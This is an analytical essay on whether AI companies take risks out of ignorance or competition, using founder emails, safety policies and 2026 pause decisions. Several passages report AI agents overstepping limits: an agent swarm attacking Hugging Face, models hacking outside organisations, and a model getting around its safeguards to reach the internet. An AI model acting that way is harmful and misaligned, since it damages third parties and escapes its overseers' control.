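Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages disclosed in the lawsuit and messages that OpenAI released itself. In the earliest, from May 2015, Sam Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind, and Altman was assuming that a rival would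 develop AI whatever he did. Within months he was asking Musk for money, so he also had a reason to write what Musk would like to hear.

OpenAI's founders expected the technology to be dangerous. In June 2015, Altman proposed making safety a "first-class requirement", and in November he planned bylaws requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wrote that month that AI was potentially the biggest near-term threat to human existence (Field, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*). The founders thought AI would be safer in their hands than in Google's, so ignorance of the danger can't explain why they started the company.

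OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind intensely. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won. Two years later Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, told him that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed down Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this distrust corresponds to an enmity close to 1, the level at which close rivals give up the most safety. But enmity can be based on a mistake, and some of what Zilis told Musk about Hassabis was second-hand rumour. Better information about what Hassabis intended might have made OpenAI's founders less eager to beat him.

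OpenAI's founders did not fully trust one another either. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected that Musk's plan for the company could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", although he had said he did not want it. In the same email, they told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Since Altman's own co-founders were unsure of his motives, outsiders should be careful about inferring them from interviews.

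An email exchange among OpenAI's founders in January 2016 comes close to a test of what a warning can do. Someone whose name is redacted in the court papers told Musk that publishing OpenAI's research might make AI more dangerous, and Musk forwarded the email to the other founders. Sutskever accepted that openness could help someone unscrupulous if AI improved very suddenly and unsafe AI was easier to build than safe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. This answer was easier to give because he thought at the time that the field still lacked the key ideas for building AI. Musk agreed with him. The warning may have influenced their long-term plans, but the incentive to recruit determined what they did next.

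### Money and the lack of an alternative

Brockman also kept private notes, which the judge in Musk's case quoted in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial. According to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), he asked himself in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, he wrote that the assurance would turn out to be a lie if OpenAI became a for-profit three months later.

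Greg Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). He also testified that his financial interests still came second to the nonprofit's mission (*Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*).

The notes are good evidence that money mattered to him, because he was writing for himself. But he was deciding who would control the company and whether it could make a profit, not whether to release a dangerous model, so the notes are little evidence of how he would have traded money against safety.

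Altman gave a different reason for bringing in investors. In October 2022, after Musk complained about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, Altman replied that OpenAI "saw no alternative" to a company with capped profits, given the capital it needed. Musk had made much the same argument. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google, and that December he said it needed billions a year immediately. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company, Tesla, advised in 2018 that a for-profit company could raise more money but that its investors might push it in the wrong direction. Musk forwarded this advice to Sutskever and Brockman, so at least two founders knew about the incentive constraint before OpenAI accepted it.

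Altman's claim holds only if OpenAI had to keep up with Google. In September 2017, Zilis reported hearing from Altman that Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism, disliked the move towards profit and might give more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. OpenAI could perhaps have continued as a smaller research group. The founders rejected this because they thought Google would then win and that this would be very bad, so Altman's claim depends on what they believed about Google.

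The trial did not settle any of this. The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide the central questions in his case (Michigan Public, 2026). The judge had also made clear that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The exhibits are not a fair sample of what the founders wrote, since each side looked for messages that would embarrass the other.

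### Microsoft measures its distance from Google

In an internal Microsoft email from June 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), chief technology officer Kevin Scott admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss the leading AI laboratories while they competed to build programs that played games. He became "very, very worried" after he looked into how well Google and Microsoft could each train large models. The email came out in the US government's antitrust case against Google, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy*.

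Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in a 2019 email that the company was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google language model, even though Google had published the design. Google had had the model for at least six months before that, so it was about a year ahead in putting it to use. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, forwarded the email to the head of finance as an explanation of "why I want us to do this", and Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI.

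Scott had corrected a false belief and told the people in charge, who acted on it. Better information is supposed to work this way, but here it led the company to speed up. The passages the court released are mostly about how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training large models, and none mentions safety. Much of the email is redacted, so this doesn't prove that Scott ignored the subject.

The 2026 trial added evidence that Microsoft's leaders also feared depending on OpenAI. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, GeekWire reports. IBM had relied on Microsoft's software for its early personal computers and later lost control of that market. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, though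 Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. Both the possible gain and the danger of depending on a partner gave Microsoft's leaders reasons to move quickly.

### Clauses about competitors

The companies have also written rivals' behavior into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards that a model with dangerous capabilities needs before release. It allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

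Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained an unconditional pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, until version 3.0 removed it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

These clauses are evidence for the incentive constraint because a competitor's actions trigger them. When a rival releases a dangerous system, OpenAI learns nothing new about the faults in its own model. A company that took risks only because it underestimated them would need rules triggered by test results, not by competitors' actions. The policy writers had also spent a long time thinking about the dangers. And because the clauses let critics accuse each company of being careful only when it is convenient, neither had much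 reason to publish them unless it expected to need them.

A more generous explanation is that withholding a dangerous capability protects the public less once a rival already offers it. What matters then is the risk the company adds, as in the invented example of a company with a determined rival. OpenAI's condition about overall risk fits this reading, and a company that cared only about the public might write the same clause. Still, knowing that its own model was dangerous would not be enough to make such a company hold back.

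Anthropic's new condition resembles the rule in *Racing to the precipice*, where the leader can be more careful when its lead is larger. The condition also makes information about rivals important, because Anthropic would have an excuse not to pause if it learned that a competitor was close behind, but not if its nearest competitor was a year behind. Nobody knows exactly how far behind a rival is, and a company that wants to continue has an incentive to believe that the gap is small. Musk told Altman in 2018 to "always overestimate competitors", and a leader who followed this advice would seldom conclude that her company could wait.

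The old pledge also shows that a promise can be easy to make when it doesn't yet require anything. Anthropic made it in 2023, when its models were far from dangerous enough to require a pause, and withdrew it once they were much more capable. Anthropic might have kept the pledge if other companies had made the same one, but we can't know.

### Public calls to slow down

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei and Hassabis both said they would prefer a slower pace if others agreed to it. Many of their employees later signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,171 signatories at frontier AI companies. It warns that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories,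 who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development.

The statement thus describes a commitment problem between companies that already see the danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Such knowledge could help companies that would hold back if they expected their rivals to do the same.

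But the signatories had also lacked information. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher with a decade in the field, wrote that the speed of progress had kept surprising her, however often she revised her predictions. Her colleague Matthew Rahtz had spent three years testing what AI systems can do, and still found the recent pace shocking. If even these specialists underestimated it, directors and officials probably did too.

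In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute. He also said that two recent developments had convinced him that companies must slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform unrelated to the task OpenAI had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

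His argument also depends on how much a delay would achieve. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about how a dangerous one would behave. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so an extra year is worth more. Someone can therefore change their mind about a pause without changing their estimate of the danger. In the invented example of a company without rivals, delaying was worth 60, and the company delayed if the chance of disaster was above 3.6%. If delaying had been worth only 30, that threshold would have been about 6.4%.

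The new evidence's effect on what Anthropic would do is harder to judge. Amodei had already favoured a slower pace in Davos, and that same month he published an essay that, according to Quartz, described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap". In September, the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Limiting the speed of progress would require coordination among companies and then among countries. He also wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The evidence seems to have made him want a slowdown more urgently, but he still thought Anthropic needed others to join it.

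Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies see their position as a prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough for both to slow down, they are in an assurance game. We can't tell from their public statements which game they are in, because companies in either one would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

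### Who gains from these statements

Executives can benefit from saying "We had no choice", because it shifts the blame for a risky decision onto their rivals. They can also benefit from calling for rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Amodei wants the government to require every company to do testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would cost its rivals more than it costs Anthropic. Karpf adds that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their appeals were a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

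A proposal can benefit the person who makes it and still be right. Outsiders can check the main facts behind Amodei's argument, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report on the Hugging Face attack. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* also work for competing companies, and no rule could give each company an advantage over all the others, though rules could still protect the whole group against newcomers.

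Altman told Musk in a private email in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, that they would "aggressively support all regulation". He therefore did not invent this position to protect a successful company. But in another email a month later, he suggested waiting until the new laboratory was under way before releasing a letter that called for regulation, so he evidently thought about how such appeals would look.

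Altman's was probably the most expensive of the September statements. He said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. If his concern for safety were false, he would have postponed a very large share sale for nothing, unless he had other reasons to wait. By Karpf's test, Altman should look more sincere than Amodei, yet Karpf trusts Altman less. A single costly act may not outweigh what Karpf already thinks of Altman, particularly when OpenAI can still sell its shares later.

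Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators could also backfire if he is insincere, because the evaluators might report that Anthropic was breaking its commitments. Karpf doubts they would. He points out that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them, whereas an evaluator at Anthropic might hope for a much better-paid job there. The promise will be worth more if the evaluators can publish without Anthropic's permission and Anthropic can't remove them.

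### Leaders who see less danger

AI leaders disagree about how dangerous AI is and whether the industry needs to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that the idea of AI as a huge danger seemed "farfetched" to him, in remarks that a journalist passed on to Musk's office. In September 2026 he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. Amodei, by contrast, said in 2025 that the chance of things going really badly was about 25%. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

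These estimates are not directly comparable, because things could go very badly without humanity dying out. But they are too far apart for everyone to be right, so at least some leaders must be making decisions with a badly mistaken view of the danger. Incentives may have produced some of these mistakes, but working for the same company does not guarantee the same opinion. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and wrote of unprecedented risks.

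Amodei and Zuckerberg hold very different views of AI's dangers, yet both kept building more capable models, which suggests that something besides their estimates of the danger was driving them. But Amodei's fear is also one of his reasons for building AI, which weakens the comparison. He argues that if careful companies in democracies don't develop the technology, authoritarian governments will control it. Someone who believes that could become more determined to stay ahead as they grew more worried about AI.

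## What AI companies did when evidence of danger arrived

Amodei and Zuckerberg differ in many ways besides their views of the danger, which limits what we can learn by comparing them. Another approach is to see whether a single company behaves differently after learning that its models are more dangerous than it thought. Such a discovery can serve as a natural experiment, in which an event outside researchers' control changes one factor and they observe what follows. But most of the events of 2026 changed what companies stood to gain or lose as well as what they knew.

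### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had unusual power to stop a risky project because they sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the business, and their duty was to its mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of them dismissed Altman. The only reason they gave the public was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Within five days they agreed to take him back, and three of the four lost their seats.

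Employees' financial interests and Microsoft both helped reverse the decision. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company might have been worth far less without Altman. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it had invested heavily in OpenAI, supplied its computing power, and offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, so OpenAI might have lost nearly all its staff if the directors had held out.

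The directors also gave employees little reason to side with them, because they did not explain what Altman had concealed or whether it affected safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not over product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in a 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show* that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

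Employees therefore never had to choose between protecting their shares and acting on clear evidence of danger. The episode is good evidence that a board needs the support of staff and business partners for its decisions to last, but weak evidence of what any of them would do if they learned that a model was dangerous.

### Incidents and pauses from July to September 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its systems were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company had learned that its agents could carry out such an attack and that its controls would not contain them.

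OpenAI responded to the attack by pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The attack set training back by weeks but did not stop OpenAI from beginning to release its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

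Other companies soon disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. On 18 September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

Some of the companies' earlier ignorance was probably avoidable. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing tests it had already run, and it announced them nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. It could have looked sooner, just as the students could have clicked a button to see the other person's payoff. If OpenAI's embarrassment prompted the search, Anthropic learned of its cases because it had an incentive to look. Google's case is less clear, because it may have known about the break-ins for months or learned of them shortly before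 the newspaper asked.

Anthropic then paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Formally, then, the length of the interruption depended on Anthropic's security and not on what rivals were doing.

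The company also suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* gives more detail from Anthropic's October filing ahead of its public share sale. Four models had reached outside computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An error had left the test environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight. The company therefore learned partly about flaws in its own testing setup, which it could fix without slowing down for long.

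OpenAI paused again in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. On 28 September, it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do in internal tests.

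Anthropic kept up its own releases, bringing out Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. A few weeks later, the commentator thezvi judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic clearly had the best model on the market again. So when OpenAI shelved a new model, it had a strong commercial reason to release one, because Anthropic had just overtaken it.

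OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is some of the year's best evidence against the view that competition always determines what AI companies do. However, the attack on Hugging Face had also changed what OpenAI stood to lose. Customers may not want a model that exceeds its instructions, and a second attack within months would have brought more lawsuits and more attention from regulators than the first, so executives who cared only about profit might have shelved the model too.

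### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model could be a cleaner test, because Amodei says no incident caused it. He announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then.

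*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time". He did not name a discovery that led to this decision. Anthropic may have come to think that the danger was greater, or decided to accept less of a danger it already knew about.

The delay came with other measures:

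- Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.
- It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.
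- It has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei wrote that the setbacks had caused "costly delays", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that would make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt.

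The last measure is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Going two weeks without the newest model is a small sacrifice for Anthropic, because its researchers can keep using the previous one and lose only the difference in capability between the two.

Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait for 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic waits on its own. He gave both figures in the same essay, so his beliefs about the danger were the same for both. An important difference is that the law would make rivals wait too. The gap between the figures is therefore a rough measure of how much competition shortens the wait at a company that already accepts the danger.

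It is only a rough measure, because asking for a law requires a company to give up much less than waiting does, and Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment. Anthropic had also asked for less in private. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, says that a draft bill Anthropic promoted in October would have let a court halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of severe harm. The threshold was more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

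### How much Anthropic gave up

Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by three months, the delay could use up almost half that lead. A lead of 6 to 12 months over a Chinese company would shrink by 12% to 23%.

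A six-week pause also delays more progress than it used to. METR, whose researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to October, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the central estimate, stopping all progress for six weeks would forgo about as much improvement as stopping for twelve weeks a year before. But Anthropic stopped much less than that, since it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and can keep improving models that have already finished pretraining.

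Anthropic seems to have accepted a longer delay earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. This is his own estimate, and he had reason to make the sacrifice look large. By his account, Anthropic was months ahead at the time, so we can't infer from the delay what it would do if it were behind its competitors.

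Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states, but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. If he means it, information could outweigh competition, but only information that convinced him safety was impossible. Evidence that raised his estimate of the chance of disaster from 25% to 40% might only lead to a longer delay.

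Amodei also argues that caution can bring commercial benefits. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the Race to the Top. If it works as he describes, the delay may help Anthropic attract staff and put pressure on its rivals, which would offset part of the delay's commercial cost. He acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

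### What OpenAI and Google did

Altman and Brockman published their own statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people superintelligent AI may become, and companies could relax those limits as safety improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The first criteria would focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, because OpenAI finds its models getting harder to monitor as they improve.

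NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises the rest of the plan. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and other tests. It says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. It asks every other frontier company to make the same commitment. But Tech Trenches points out that the statement gives no numerical threshold or timetable and does not say who would enforce the limits.

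OpenAI also admits that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It has decided to publish its own progress on perplexity, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies can pace themselves if they trust each other to do the same, seeing a rival's progress sooner makes restraint easier to sustain. Figures that a company publishes about itself will help less than an outsider's measurements, especially if Google and Anthropic don't publish theirs.

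Google kept releasing models, bringing out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article that mocks Amodei's proposals. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents by the research firm Artificial Analysis.

Google made all of these releases before Amodei published his essay, so they were not a reply to it. But they suggest that a major competitor kept up its pace while OpenAI and Anthropic were holding some work back. Google had some of the same information. Logan Kilpatrick, who works there, said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google may have judged these signs less alarming than Amodei did, or it may have seen both the same danger and an opportunity to catch up.

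### Other reasons to slow down

Anthropic had already decided on the delay when Amodei announced it. In its filing of 26 October, the company told investors that it had recently postponed the pretraining of a frontier model for more than a month, almost certainly the same delay. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe company. Both events came too late to cause the delay, although they may explain why Amodei wrote about it when he did.

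Anthropic also gave a more commercial reason for the delay in its filing. It said it wanted to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who stole them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. But they are also among the company's most valuable property, so even a company unconcerned about catastrophe would want to protect them. The alignment work Amodei emphasised in his essay is better evidence of concern about the danger.

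Anthropic could honestly say that no incident caused the delay and still have been influenced by the summer's incidents. It warned investors that an accident involving any company's frontier AI could trigger a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also told them that people harmed by its models might sue, CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face therefore changed Anthropic's incentives as well as OpenAI's. Anthropic also had a particularly strong reason to avoid an accident of its own because it was preparing to sell $81 billion of shares.

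The competition changed too. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, said that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it down by about as much as Anthropic's delay. If so, Anthropic could wait six weeks without falling further behind OpenAI. He also thought that Chinese companies had begun to lag because American companies had made it harder to train rival models on their outputs. The delay would then partly reflect information about rivals, which made waiting seem less of a competitive disadvantage, rather than new information about the danger.

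The rise in Anthropic's share price on 30 November is poor evidence of what investors think a training delay costs. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened and closed 15.9% higher, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Investors who had read the filing had also known about the delay for five weeks.

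New shareholders may also have less influence over Amodei than the listing suggests. According to thezvi, Anthropic's founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and has since raised more from the share sale. It could probably survive a delay much longer than six weeks. But it has agreed to pay about $450 billion for computing over the next seven to ten years, and it must pay most of that even if it falls behind and loses customers.

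Anthropic also gave investors a different impression of its plans. According to thezvi's reading of the filing, the company does not intend to pace the frontier alone, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to automate its own research. In the essay, Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He means a process with no human involvement, so his position is compatible with the filing. But a company that believes it must automate nearly everything to survive has a strong incentive to define human involvement loosely.

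Some critics doubt that there was a real delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and was refining them, as it would have done anyway. A false statement in a share prospectus carries legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. A third commenter, Jacob Young, expects that an employee would expose a fake pause. Outsiders still can't tell how much of the six weeks Anthropic would have spent on the same work without safety concerns.

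### Three readings of the same events

The table compares three explanations of why OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down.

| Reading | Why the companies slowed down | Evidence that fits | Evidence that fits poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | They learned that AI was more dangerous, or advancing faster, than they had thought | Most pauses followed discoveries, and OpenAI shelved a model after Anthropic had overtaken it | Anthropic waits 14 days alone but wants 60 to 90 days for everyone |
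| Incentive | Accidents became more expensive, and short delays cost little | The delays lasted weeks, new products kept appearing, and better security protects trade secrets | Anthropic says it gave up much of its lead by holding back Mythos |
| Mixed | New evidence made them willing to pay for safety, but only while they could keep their place in the race | They acted alone on small steps and asked for rules on larger ones | Almost any short delay fits, so the reading is hard to test |

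The mixed reading seems the most plausible, because neither of the others explains why a company would take costly steps alone and then stop well short of what it thinks everyone should do. RogerDearnaley gives a simple version of the reasoning. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. It will then want everyone to slow down but will refuse to drop out alone. If new evidence lowered both figures by 20 points, Anthropic would be more worried and have even more reason to want an agreement, but it would still refuse to drop out alone.

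Anthropic's safety policy contains a similar argument. If careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This argument holds only if Anthropic is safer than its rivals. The Center for AI Safety's coalition evidently doubts that Anthropic is safe, and a company has an obvious motive to believe that it is. An outside comparison of the companies' safeguards could therefore affect Anthropic's decision more than another forecast of the overall danger.

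We would need to see a longer delay to tell the readings apart. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is 12 weeks ahead of its rival. For each week of delay, it loses 1 unit of value while it leads and 10 units once the rival has overtaken it. One chief executive thinks a week of safety work is worth 2 units, and another, who sees more danger, thinks it is worth 20. If the work takes six weeks, both finish it, and outsiders see identical delays. If it takes 20 weeks, the first gives up after 12 and resumes racing, while the second finishes and the company loses 92 units in total.

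If a company learned of a danger and held back for many months, while rivals overtook it and no law required it to wait, that would be strong evidence that risky decisions come from a lack of information rather than from incentives. OpenAI came closest to this in September, but the threat of lawsuits and regulation had grown at the same time. If a company resumed training as soon as a rival caught up, before finishing its safety work, competition would be the better explanation.

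Anthropic may face a mild version of this test in January. If its security or alignment work is behind schedule by then and Google's latest models are ahead of its own, it will have to choose between following its new standard and protecting its competitive position. If the evaluators it has given access are free to publish, they could help outsiders judge that choice.

A second test would change what rivals do while keeping the evidence of danger the same. If Google and OpenAI agreed to wait 60 days before using new models to build their successors, and Anthropic then extended its own wait from 14 days to 60 without learning anything new about the risk, that would show that its rivals' behaviour had kept it from waiting longer.

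## How governments have decided about AI risk

AI companies that won't slow down alone have asked governments to make everyone slow down. Officials have the power to do this, but they also worry about foreign rivals and voters, and they can misjudge both. For three recent decisions, there is enough evidence of what officials knew to ask what better analysis would have changed.

### The American answer to pacing

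President Trump did not take up the companies' call for pacing. When he met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said on 29 September, adding that there would probably be no second place (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Super intelligence is his administration's official term for AI.

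He made that remark as he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. The companies promised four layers of oversight:

- internal controls on what their models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports

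The accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

These promises could ease an information problem inside a company, like the one at NASA before the Challenger launch. But the companies had asked for a way to slow down together. The accord sets no limit on speed, and the auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals learn nothing that would make it safer to slow down.

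Another forecast of the danger would probably not have changed Trump's answer. The heads of the leading companies had already warned him, and their warning was unusually credible because they were asking for limits on their own products. He gave the risk of losing to China as his reason for refusing, so an adviser who wanted to change his mind would have had to address that.

Trump may also have had reasons he didn't give. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, and notes that AI stocks fell in the week after the companies called for a slowdown. Congressional elections were five weeks away when Trump signed the accord. Even if he thought China was far behind, he could still have refused to risk a fall in the market.

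### Selling chips to the rival

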